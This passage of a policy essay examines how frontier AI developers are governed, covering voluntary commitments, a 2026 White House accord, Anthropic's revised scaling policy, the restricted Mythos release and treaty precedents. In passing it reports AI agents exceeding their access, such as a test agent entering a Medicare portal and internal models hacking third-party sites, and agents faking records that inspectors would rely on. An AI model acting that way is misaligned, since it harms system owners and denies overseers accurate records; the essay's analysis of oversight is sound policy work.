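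The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The top six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The average for protecting model parameters was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and developers have good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. Apple also had only five months to act. But the scores may be too generous in some respects, because a company gets full credit for things it would have done anyway. The study is better evidence of how much outsiders could verify than of how companies behaved, and outsiders could verify very little about the protection of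 parameters.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments define what counts as meeting them and that companies publish what they have done, perhaps within six months. The next White House agreement with frontier developers followed neither recommendation.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All five American developers on Sexton's list of frontier models signed, but Mistral and DeepSeek did not.

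The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the short text. Each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
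3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company acts on them.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government criticised the pact's wording. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" have these controls, and the official argued that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove a breach. The official found the firmer word "will" only in the promise to meet regularly about standards. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since the pact's closing lines also state that the companies "are committed to doing this".

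The accord sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Companies also do not have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

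Public promises can have some legal effect even if they carry no penalties. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when firms broke their own privacy policies. But the agency would struggle to prove deception about "robust internal controls". The accord does not define that phrase or propose a way to measure it, as the AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky pointed out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

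The first layer of controls is meant to prevent events like the Medicare intrusion in June. If the accord had existed then and OpenAI had followed it, a better-contained test might have kept the agent out of the portal. But the accord would not have entitled Australia to earlier notice. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the reported terms do not require anyone to tell a system's owner that an agent has entered it.

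Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A board committee with its own auditor could make it harder for managers to ignore a warning, but outsiders will not know whether it does unless the company chooses to tell them. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

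### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason for dropping its earlier safety pledge. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Williams and Freund report a further reason, that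 the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. A model would qualify, for example, if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

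Suppose, however, that Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish such a model, and that one rival is careful and the other reckless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are safe. A single reckless company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise, and another dangerous model would be most worrying in this same situation.

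Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies, many of which based their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

Some critics felt misled about how firm Anthropic's promise had been. Earlier versions of the policy had an escape clause in a footnote. By the second version, this clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

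After a negative first reaction, Williams and Freund came to see Anthropic's new policy more favourably. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund would rather a company were honest about its limits than left in place a promise it would not follow. That is a fair defence of the new policy, but it also implies that the original promise would never have constrained the company much.

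In April, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic gained the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewer, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

In July, Anthropic and OpenAI paused training on their new models after disclosing that internal models had hacked third-party sites. They largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Anthropic thus paused without having promised to. But no outsider could have forced it to pause, and none had a say in when the new safeguards were good enough to restart.

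### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. In internal tests, the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system used to run firewalls. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model to find a way to take over a program remotely and have a working attack the next morning. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired at the time of the announcement, so a general release could have helped attackers before defenders had time to respond.

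Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing and gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, donated $4 million to open-source software groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned.

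The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model, although Digital Watch connects the restricted release to it. The thresholds in version 3.0 concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyber attacks. Anthropic chose to restrict the release and could have chosen otherwise without breaking its promises.

Withholding the model is easy to defend, but the choice of recipients is more debatable. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and several of them, including Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested or agreed to invest in Anthropic. These companies also run much of the software the world depends on, so their selection does not prove favouritism. A repair to OpenBSD also protects a clinic in Nairobi as much as a bank in New York. But a Brazilian health ministry might have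 given hospital software higher priority, and it had no formal way to argue for that.

Anthropic's board could presumably have reviewed the choice, but nobody outside the company had clear authority to do so. Anthropic briefed American officials, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government, but no law required it to, and CAISI had no power to change the list. The European Commission had doubtful authority over the model and could not yet enforce the AI Act against developers. The US Commerce Department could restrict foreigners' access, as it did with two later models in June, but this power only allowed it to remove recipients, not add them. A commentary in UN Today said there was no government mandate, international oversight or national accountability.

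Executive Order 14409 gave the American government a limited role in June through a voluntary review. CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* explains that this review comes before a model's release to "other trusted partners". Another release like Project Glasswing would fit that description, and the government could help choose the partners, but other countries would have no part in it.

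### The case for private governance

The Mythos release also shows why some people would leave such decisions largely to companies. Anthropic knew what the model could do before any regulator did, and its engineers understood the flaws. It could restrict access without waiting for a legislature to define a dangerous model in law. OpenAI did not need such a law either when it announced in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

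In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) tries to keep this speed and expertise while adding an outside check. He argues that government regulators would adapt too slowly. For example, many legal thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He also thinks rules should apply to the company as a whole, because a model may change almost weekly.

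Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. A developer could opt in to oversight by one of them. If that body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the law would protect the developer from claims for compensation over what users did with its models.

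In the earlier example, a customer attacked Brazilian hospitals with an American company's model. If the company held a certificate, the hospitals could not win compensation from it for that misuse in an American court. A Brazilian court might still award them damages, but an American court might well refuse to help collect the money. In return, the hospitals would have had whatever protection the higher standard of care gave them before the attack. The Medicare intrusion seems to fall outside the legal shield, because OpenAI was running the agent itself and no customer misused it.

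The scheme depends on the private bodies staying strict. But they would need developers as clients, and a developer that disliked one body's demands could move to a more lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this. The scheme is also voluntary, so developers with little to fear from American lawsuits, probably including some foreign developers of open-weight models, would have little reason to join.

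### Self-interest, exit and voice

Companies that govern themselves have to judge their own products while they compete for customers and investors. They can still choose well, as the Mythos release shows, but Anthropic could restrict that model and still sell its others. A company would face a harder test if its only competitive model turned out to be dangerous a month before it ran out of money. Ordinary liability law gives such a company some reason to be careful, but it mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and a firm close to bankruptcy has little left to lose in a lawsuit.

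Companies can also leave a voluntary system or never join it, so their promises are least reliable when keeping them would hurt their business. Meta did not sign the EU's code of practice, and Anthropic rewrote its main promise when it thought competition required the change.

People who might be harmed have no vote on the norms companies set for themselves. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, read the Joint Commitment as an agreement "not to give the public a voice", according to Nautilus. The board committee the commitment calls for would answer mainly to the company and its shareholders. Foreigners have even less say than Americans, who can at least vote for a government with power over the company.

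OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI innovation, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

### The laws that companies ask for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large American developers. The companies disagree most about whether a government should be able to stop a model's release.

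| Company | Government's role before release | Power to stop a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models | Yes, for a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
| OpenAI | CAISI evaluates the most capable models | No | Yearly audits |
| Google | A supervised industry body receives the developer's own certification | No discretionary power | Yearly audits, at first of whether the company followed its own process |
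| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator licenses models | Yes, by refusing a licence | Tests tied to the licence |
| Meta | Government receives partly trained models and technical staff | No | None mentioned |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most far-reaching proposal. In September he called for slower development of new models until safeguards caught up, and for a law requiring transparency, outside audits and permanent evaluators inside every American frontier company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to embedded evaluators. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed letting the government block risky training and having developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

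Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched its public position. It publicly calls for assessors to be assigned at random, which would stop developers from picking friendly ones, but its leaked draft bill would have let developers pay their own assessors.

Google's plan resembles Demis Hassabis's proposal for a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Under Google's plan, a developer would certify itself to a Federal AI Regulation Organization before releasing a significantly more capable model. Industry funding could pay for staff whom a government agency could not afford, but a body that depends on a few very large companies for its budget may struggle to discipline them.

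Meta rejects any review before release. Mark Zuckerberg argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. His policy statement does not mention external audits, although he signed the Joint Commitment, which calls for them.

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty, so a government that underfunded CAISI would in effect be waiving the review. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

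The blueprint would require companies to report serious incidents involving "deployed models". That requirement probably would not have covered the Medicare intrusion, which happened during an internal test 16 days after OpenAI published the blueprint. By October, OpenAI was telling the Australian parliament that it would welcome a duty to report such incidents.

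## How other industries turned duties of states into duties of companies

A company can withdraw its own promises, and a norm addressed to states may have no effect on the company. Governments have faced the same problem with chemical manufacturers, satellite operators, armed security firms and sellers of hacking tools. They kept the international rules addressed to states and tried several ways of extending them to companies, with uneven results.

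### The implementing duty

An implementing duty, which a state can meet only by passing and enforcing rules that bind companies, is meant to work through a chain of five steps:

1. A treaty obliges states to regulate an activity.
2. Each state passes a law that binds companies.
3. Companies change what they do, for example by keeping records or applying for a licence.
4. Inspectors check whether they have.
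5. A company that breaks the law loses something, such as money or its licence.

Under a duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps but can choose which ones. An implementing duty specifies at least some of the steps, so a state that promised to pass a law and hasn't is in breach even if no company has hurt anyone. Other states can check by asking for a copy of the law.

A company's obligations come from domestic law. Suppose a state joins a treaty against nerve agents but never makes it a crime to produce them, and a company there produces 50 kilograms of one. The state has broken the treaty, but prosecutors can't charge the company with a nerve-agent offence, and it may not have broken any other rule about nerve agents.

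### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most complete version of this chain. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its drafters could not also ban all the ingredients, because ordinary industry needs many of them. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty's *Article VII* requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to back this with criminal penalties. Each state must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other members.

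The duty is narrower for acts abroad. A state must extend its criminal law to its nationals there only if they are "natural persons", meaning human beings. It must be able to prosecute a manager of its nationality who makes a weapon at a foreign plant, but the treaty does not oblige it to prosecute the company.

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers lawful chemistry. The full treaty text, published by the OPCW, requires states to declare the relevant chemicals and plants every year and give inspectors access. The treaty sorts the most sensitive chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. *Overview of Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Obligations* (2006), a one-page guide for American companies from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the annual thresholds.

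| Chemicals | Plant must declare above | Routine inspection possible above | Minimum notice of a routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons such as sarin, and their closest ingredients | 100 grams | 100 grams | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: other key ingredients, with some commercial use | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
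| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

A plant that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare it but is too small for a routine inspection. If it makes 250 tonnes, inspectors may visit up to twice a year, usually for a day. The last category covers plants that make no scheduled chemicals but have equipment that could probably be switched to making more dangerous ones.

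The schedules also restrict trade. Companies may sell Schedule 1 chemicals only to buyers in member states. The same rule covers Schedule 2 chemicals, except in consumer goods and weak mixtures. When a government stays out of the treaty, its manufacturers therefore lose customers, and American chemical companies lobbied for ratification in 1997.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how the United Kingdom passes its treaty duties on to companies. The Act requires companies, universities and individuals to supply information and admit the OPCW's inspectors. Officials collect data from about 350 organisations a year and send it to the OPCW. In 2025 they licensed 11 organisations to handle Schedule 1 chemicals for medicine or research. The OPCW carried out five inspections that year and left no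 issues unresolved. Three were at makers of unscheduled organic chemicals. Sixty-six organisations had filed declarations in that category, so at that rate each would be inspected about once every 22 years on average.

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). It planned 210 for 2026, but the director-general warned that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing them all.

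National legislation is less complete. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 166 of the 193 member states had reported a domestic law to the agency, and that 130 had a law covering all the basic measures. After 28 years, about a third of members still lacked such a law or had not reported one. These figures rely on states' own reports, and only nine of the 27 states with no reported law answered the agency's latest request for information.

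A Belgian case shows how late enforcement can come. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) revealed that three companies were being prosecuted over exports of isopropanol, which is ordinary rubbing alcohol but also an ingredient of sarin. Isopropanol is on none of the treaty's schedules, and the companies needed a licence only because of EU sanctions from 2013. According to VRT NWS's *Flemish companies exported chemicals to Syria*, one company exported it five times, and customs officers noticed only when the chemicals were already in Syria. An Antwerp court convicted all three companies in 2019 over a larger quantity, 168 tonnes. Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019) reports that the court fined them more than €900,000 but suspended all but €200,000. It also sentenced two managers, one to 12 months and the other to a suspended four months.

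The treaty's most notable failure involved a government. Syria joined in 2013, and the Assad government declared its weapons programme but hid part of it. By March 2026 the OPCW had settled only seven of 26 open questions about that declaration, and more than 100 further sites may have been involved. Syria's new authorities added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the declaration on 15 June 2026, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Hiru News, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*).

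Routine inspectors check what a government has declared, so they have little information to work from when the government is lying. One member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The OPCW's director-general told members in March that his staff had no authority to start their own investigation into the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan. A private company is less able than a government to hide something, provided its own government wants to find it.

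The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also obliges its members to ban work on such weapons in their territory, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Members negotiated for years over an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### Private activity in space

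Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty lets companies operate in space but makes states more directly responsible for them. It was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow businesses too.

The *Outer Space Treaty* (NTI) makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. It also requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities, so the state must keep supervising them after it licenses a launch.

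Under the general rules of attribution, an affected state usually has to prove that the home state directed or controlled the company. On the usual reading, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty removes that requirement. If an American company's satellite interfered with a Japanese one, Japan would still have to show that the interference broke an international rule, but not that an American official had ordered it. Some lawyers read the article more narrowly, as a duty to make sure that companies comply.

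States are also liable for damage caused by their space objects, according to a summary from the UN's space office, UNOOSA. Under a 1972 convention, the state that launched an object, or whose territory it was launched from, must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless. Canada claimed compensation under these rules after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. A government that may have to pay for damage by a private rocket has good reason to license the company and require it to have insurance.

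Space law has no international inspectors, so the quality of supervision depends on each national regulator. In 2023 the US Federal Communications Commission fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving an old satellite in a lower orbit than it had promised. This was the commission's first fine over space debris, half a century after the treaty, and it was very small for a company of Dish's size.

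A more serious weakness was that the commission could not reverse a launch it had refused to authorise. In December 2017 it refused to authorise four tiny satellites belonging to Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because other operators might not be able to track them and avoid a collision. An Indian rocket carried them into orbit the following month anyway. Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and later received a licence for a larger fleet. SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

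The treaty also leaves "continuing supervision" undefined. Moriba Jah, an aerospace engineer who studies orbital traffic, considers Article VI especially important now that companies operate large fleets of satellites. SpaceX owns most of the more than 10,000 working satellites in orbit. A regulator that once tracked a few dozen spacecraft must now rely heavily on the operator's data.

### Private military companies

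In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. American courts later convicted four of the guards, and President Trump pardoned all four in 2020. The shooting gave urgency to an initiative by Switzerland and the Red Cross on armed contractors, and in 2008 seventeen states, including the United States and China, agreed on the Montreux Document. About 60 states now support it.

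The Montreux Document restates existing law without adding to it. It covers the duties of the state that hires a private military or security company, the state where the company works and the company's home state. The hiring state, for instance, may not use a contractor to escape its obligations under the law of war. A second part lists more than 70 good practices, such as checking a company's record before licensing it.

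The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers of 2010 is a separate text for companies. It limits the use of force, bans torture and requires companies to vet and train their staff. By 2013 more than 700 companies had signed it, at a time when signing involved no outside check. An association to oversee the code opened in Geneva that year, controlled jointly by governments, companies and civil society groups. Fewer than 150 companies joined it at the start.

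To gain certification, a member first has an auditor assess its management against a recognised standard, such as ISO 18788. The auditor checks, for example, whether the company has a procedure for investigating shootings and keeps records of its guards' training. The company then gives the association further information about human rights, and the association decides whether to certify it. The association also monitors members, receives complaints and can suspend or expel a company.

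A certificate is better evidence of a security company's paperwork than of its guards' behaviour. The company pays the auditor, and an auditor at headquarters sees little of what happens at a checkpoint in a war zone. The association cannot fine anyone or compensate a victim. There is little public evidence on whether certified companies commit fewer abuses than others. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because careful companies are probably more likely to apply for certification.

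The code of conduct for private security companies has more force where states have attached legal or commercial consequences to it. Swiss law requires companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to join the code's association, and the US State Department requires membership for its main contract for guarding diplomats. These companies would lose a legal right to operate or a valuable customer if they left the association.

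Russia does not support the Montreux Document, and Russia's Wagner Group never joined the association, so the association could not threaten it with expulsion. In March 2022, Malian troops and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura, according to UN human rights investigators. Witnesses and Western governments identified the foreign fighters as Wagner. The Malian government, which should have been supervising Wagner, was its main client in the country.

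### Commercial hacking tools

Frontier AI most resembles the trade in commercial hacking tools, such as spyware and ready-made ways into phones and networks. British intelligence says about 100 countries have bought such tools. France and the United Kingdom launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to restrain the trade without banning it.

Like the Montreux initiative, the Pall Mall Process started with states. The UK government's *Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary. Governments that support it say they will limit export licences to a named user and a lawful purpose, check the companies they buy from, and look at ways to exclude irresponsible sellers from public contracts. They also say they will explore ways to encourage sellers to assess their effects on human rights. Supporters could do all of this through binding national law, and *Good Practice Guide on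 Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) explains how existing export controls can apply. But the code does not require them to pass any law to implement it.

The organisers of the Pall Mall Process then consulted on a text for industry and received 68 responses, 27 of them from private companies (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*). The responses showed that companies vetted their customers and suppliers very unevenly. On 11 November 2026, governments adopted guidelines for the industry. The guidelines mainly ask companies to vet customers, build in safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). They ask companies only to "consider" remedies for victims.

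The guidelines are non-binding and carry no penalties. Unlike the code for security companies, they come from governments, and no association certifies the companies that follow them. Any pressure to follow them will have to come from governments, through what they buy and which exports they license.

Only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference adopted the text, according to Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*. The 14 include the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, but not Israel, which is home to several of the best-known spyware companies, or Greece, which had a major spyware scandal.

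Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that drafting the states' code led to debates inside governments that had not happened before. The industry guidelines are less than a month old, so it is too early to know whether they change what companies do. Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that human rights groups already say the guidelines fall short. In *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Amirfar (2026) wants states to work towards binding, enforceable rules instead.

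Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, is among the critics who think the whole approach is a mistake. She argues that the process moves states from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. Computertrends' *Británie a Francie představily první pravidla pro firmy obchodující s hackerskými nástroji* notes that the industry text does not challenge uses that states consider legitimate for national security or fighting organised crime, which gives her argument some support. The organisers could reply that around 100 countries have already bought the tools, so a text that condemned all use would have attracted even fewer signatures.

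The case of Paragon, an Israeli spyware company, shows that a seller's good intentions may do little to prevent abuse. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that Paragon presented itself as an ethical supplier and paid a Washington consultancy to help draft its commitments. In early 2025 it became caught up in a scandal over the targeting of journalists and activists in Italy, and it cut ties with its Italian customers. Cutting ties is roughly what a company should do under the new guidelines, but Paragon did so after the targeting. The scandal is evidence against relying on a company's own ethics, but not against either code, since it predates both.

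Sellers can also avoid export controls. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* studies the brokers and resellers who connect spyware makers with buyers, often in secret. In *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, Panagiotopoulos (2026) retells one of its cases, in which the spyware company Quadream set up a reseller to promote its product outside Israel and avoid EU export controls. The new guidelines also cover resellers and investors, but the market has more than 500 participants in over 40 countries. As European rules tighten, suppliers are growing in India, Malaysia and Singapore, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market*.

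### What would transfer to AI

The precedents reach companies by different routes, and they differ most in who checks the companies.

| Precedent | Duty on states | How it reaches companies | Who checks companies | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Binding, with specified laws | Criminal law, licences and mandatory declarations | National authority and OPCW inspectors | Prosecution, fines, prison for managers |
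| Biological Weapons Convention | Binding, in general terms | National law | National authorities, if anyone | Whatever national law provides |
| Outer Space Treaty | Binding, with responsibility for private activity | National licences | The licensing state | Fines, loss of a licence |
| Montreux Document and industry code | Restates existing law and adds voluntary practices | Contracts, some national laws, and membership of the association | Commercial auditors and the association | Suspension, expulsion, lost contracts |
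| Pall Mall Process | Voluntary | Government purchasing and export licences | Officials who buy tools or license exports | Lost sales or licences |

Whether any of these would suit AI depends partly on whether regulators can count what they want to control. The chemical thresholds work because 200 tonnes of phosgene is more dangerous than 2 tonnes. Training compute is the nearest equivalent for a model but a much poorer guide to danger, because better tools can make a model more capable without further training. Regulators could count chips, data centres and developers more reliably than dangerous abilities.

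Inspection would also be harder. Chemists can sample a tank, and rival governments can track a satellite. Large data centres are easy to find, but from outside a training run looks much like any other heavy computing. An inspector would therefore depend on the developer's records, and OpenAI's agents have shown that they can fake such records. The chemical treaty's notice periods would be far too long, because a developer could copy a model elsewhere and delete the original well before inspectors arrived. Even heavy objects can be moved before an inspection. OPCW staff arranged to examine 75 suspicious gas cylinders at a Syrian military base in January 2026, but found on arrival that somebody had removed them in December, reportedly to a scrapyard.

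Having fewer companies to watch makes frontier AI easier to regulate than chemicals. A regulator would have to watch seven leading AI developers, whereas British officials alone deal with about 350 organisations that handle chemicals. Permanent inspectors at all seven developers would cost very little compared with what these companies spend on computers. This advantage would shrink if the rules also had to cover the thousands of companies that adapt open-weight models.

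Participation by the leading states matters more when there are so few companies. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the chemical and space treaties, but Israel has not joined the Pall Mall guidelines and Russia has not joined the Montreux Document. Five of the seven developers on the list are American, one is Chinese and one is French, so an AI treaty without the United States would miss most of them. China's absence would still be serious, because its open-weight models spread widely and because American officials would have an excuse to stay out.

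The largest difference between AI models and chemicals or satellites is that models are easy to copy. Someone who steals a kilogram of sarin needs ingredients, equipment and skill to make more, while someone who steals a model can make a thousand copies the same afternoon, although running them still takes computers. Hacking tools are also easy to copy, which is one reason export controls don't fully contain them. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can arrive after a plant has started production and still prevent most of the harm, but an inspector who arrives the day after an open-weight model is published is too late to stop copies from spreading.

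## Proposals to link duties of states with rules for AI developers

One treaty on AI already exists, and governments and scholars have proposed several other ways to link states' duties with rules for developers. Useful points of comparison are whom each arrangement binds, what triggers its duties, who checks compliance, what follows a breach, and what happens to states and companies that stay out.

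### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States outside Europe can join, and the United States signed on the first day, along with the United Kingdom and the EU.

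Signing the convention commits a state to very little. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it then binds only the states that ratify. Rice and Lindsey Curtet described its support in early 2025 as limited. President Trump has since rejected international control of AI, so American ratification looks unlikely.

The convention binds states, and each one must apply it to its own public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state can either apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks they create. It must declare which it has chosen.

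Suppose one state passes a law requiring developers to assess how their models could affect human rights, while another publishes voluntary guidance and declares it an appropriate measure. Both would claim to comply with the convention. The second state's claim is weaker because measures must fit the convention's purpose, but no court is responsible for deciding whether they do. The clause therefore imposes only a diluted duty to implement the convention, since a state must do something about private developers but doesn't have to pass a law.

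The exemptions matter even more for frontier models. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. Research before release is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The test that led to the Medicare intrusion would probably stay exempt, since the agent apparently reached no personal data, but a test in which an agent was likely to disable a hospital's network would not be exempt.

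States that ratify the convention report to one another at regular conferences and settle their disputes by negotiation. The convention has no inspectors and places no obligations on states that do not join.

### Paired norms for military AI

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is working on the military uses that the convention leaves out, addressing states and companies separately. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) looks at which lessons from the UN's norms for states in cyberspace could apply to future talks on military AI. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are developing voluntary guidelines for companies, described in UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*.

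Pairing norms for states with guidelines for industry could fill a gap in the eleven cyber norms, which cover what states should do and address companies only in the commentary. States would probably link the two through their purchasing. A defence ministry that accepts a norm on testing can write the matching industry guideline into its contracts, and a supplier that ignores the guideline is then in breach.

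The project is at an early stage. UNIDIR (2026) reports that it launched the framework in February at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, after a closed meeting with industry. It names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors. Others have chosen to stay anonymous, and contributing does not commit a company to anything.

Governments can also use purchasing contracts to restrain AI developers only if they want those restraints themselves. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted limits on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon wanted removed. A ministry in the Pentagon's position would leave such a guideline out of the contract.

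### The Call for Control

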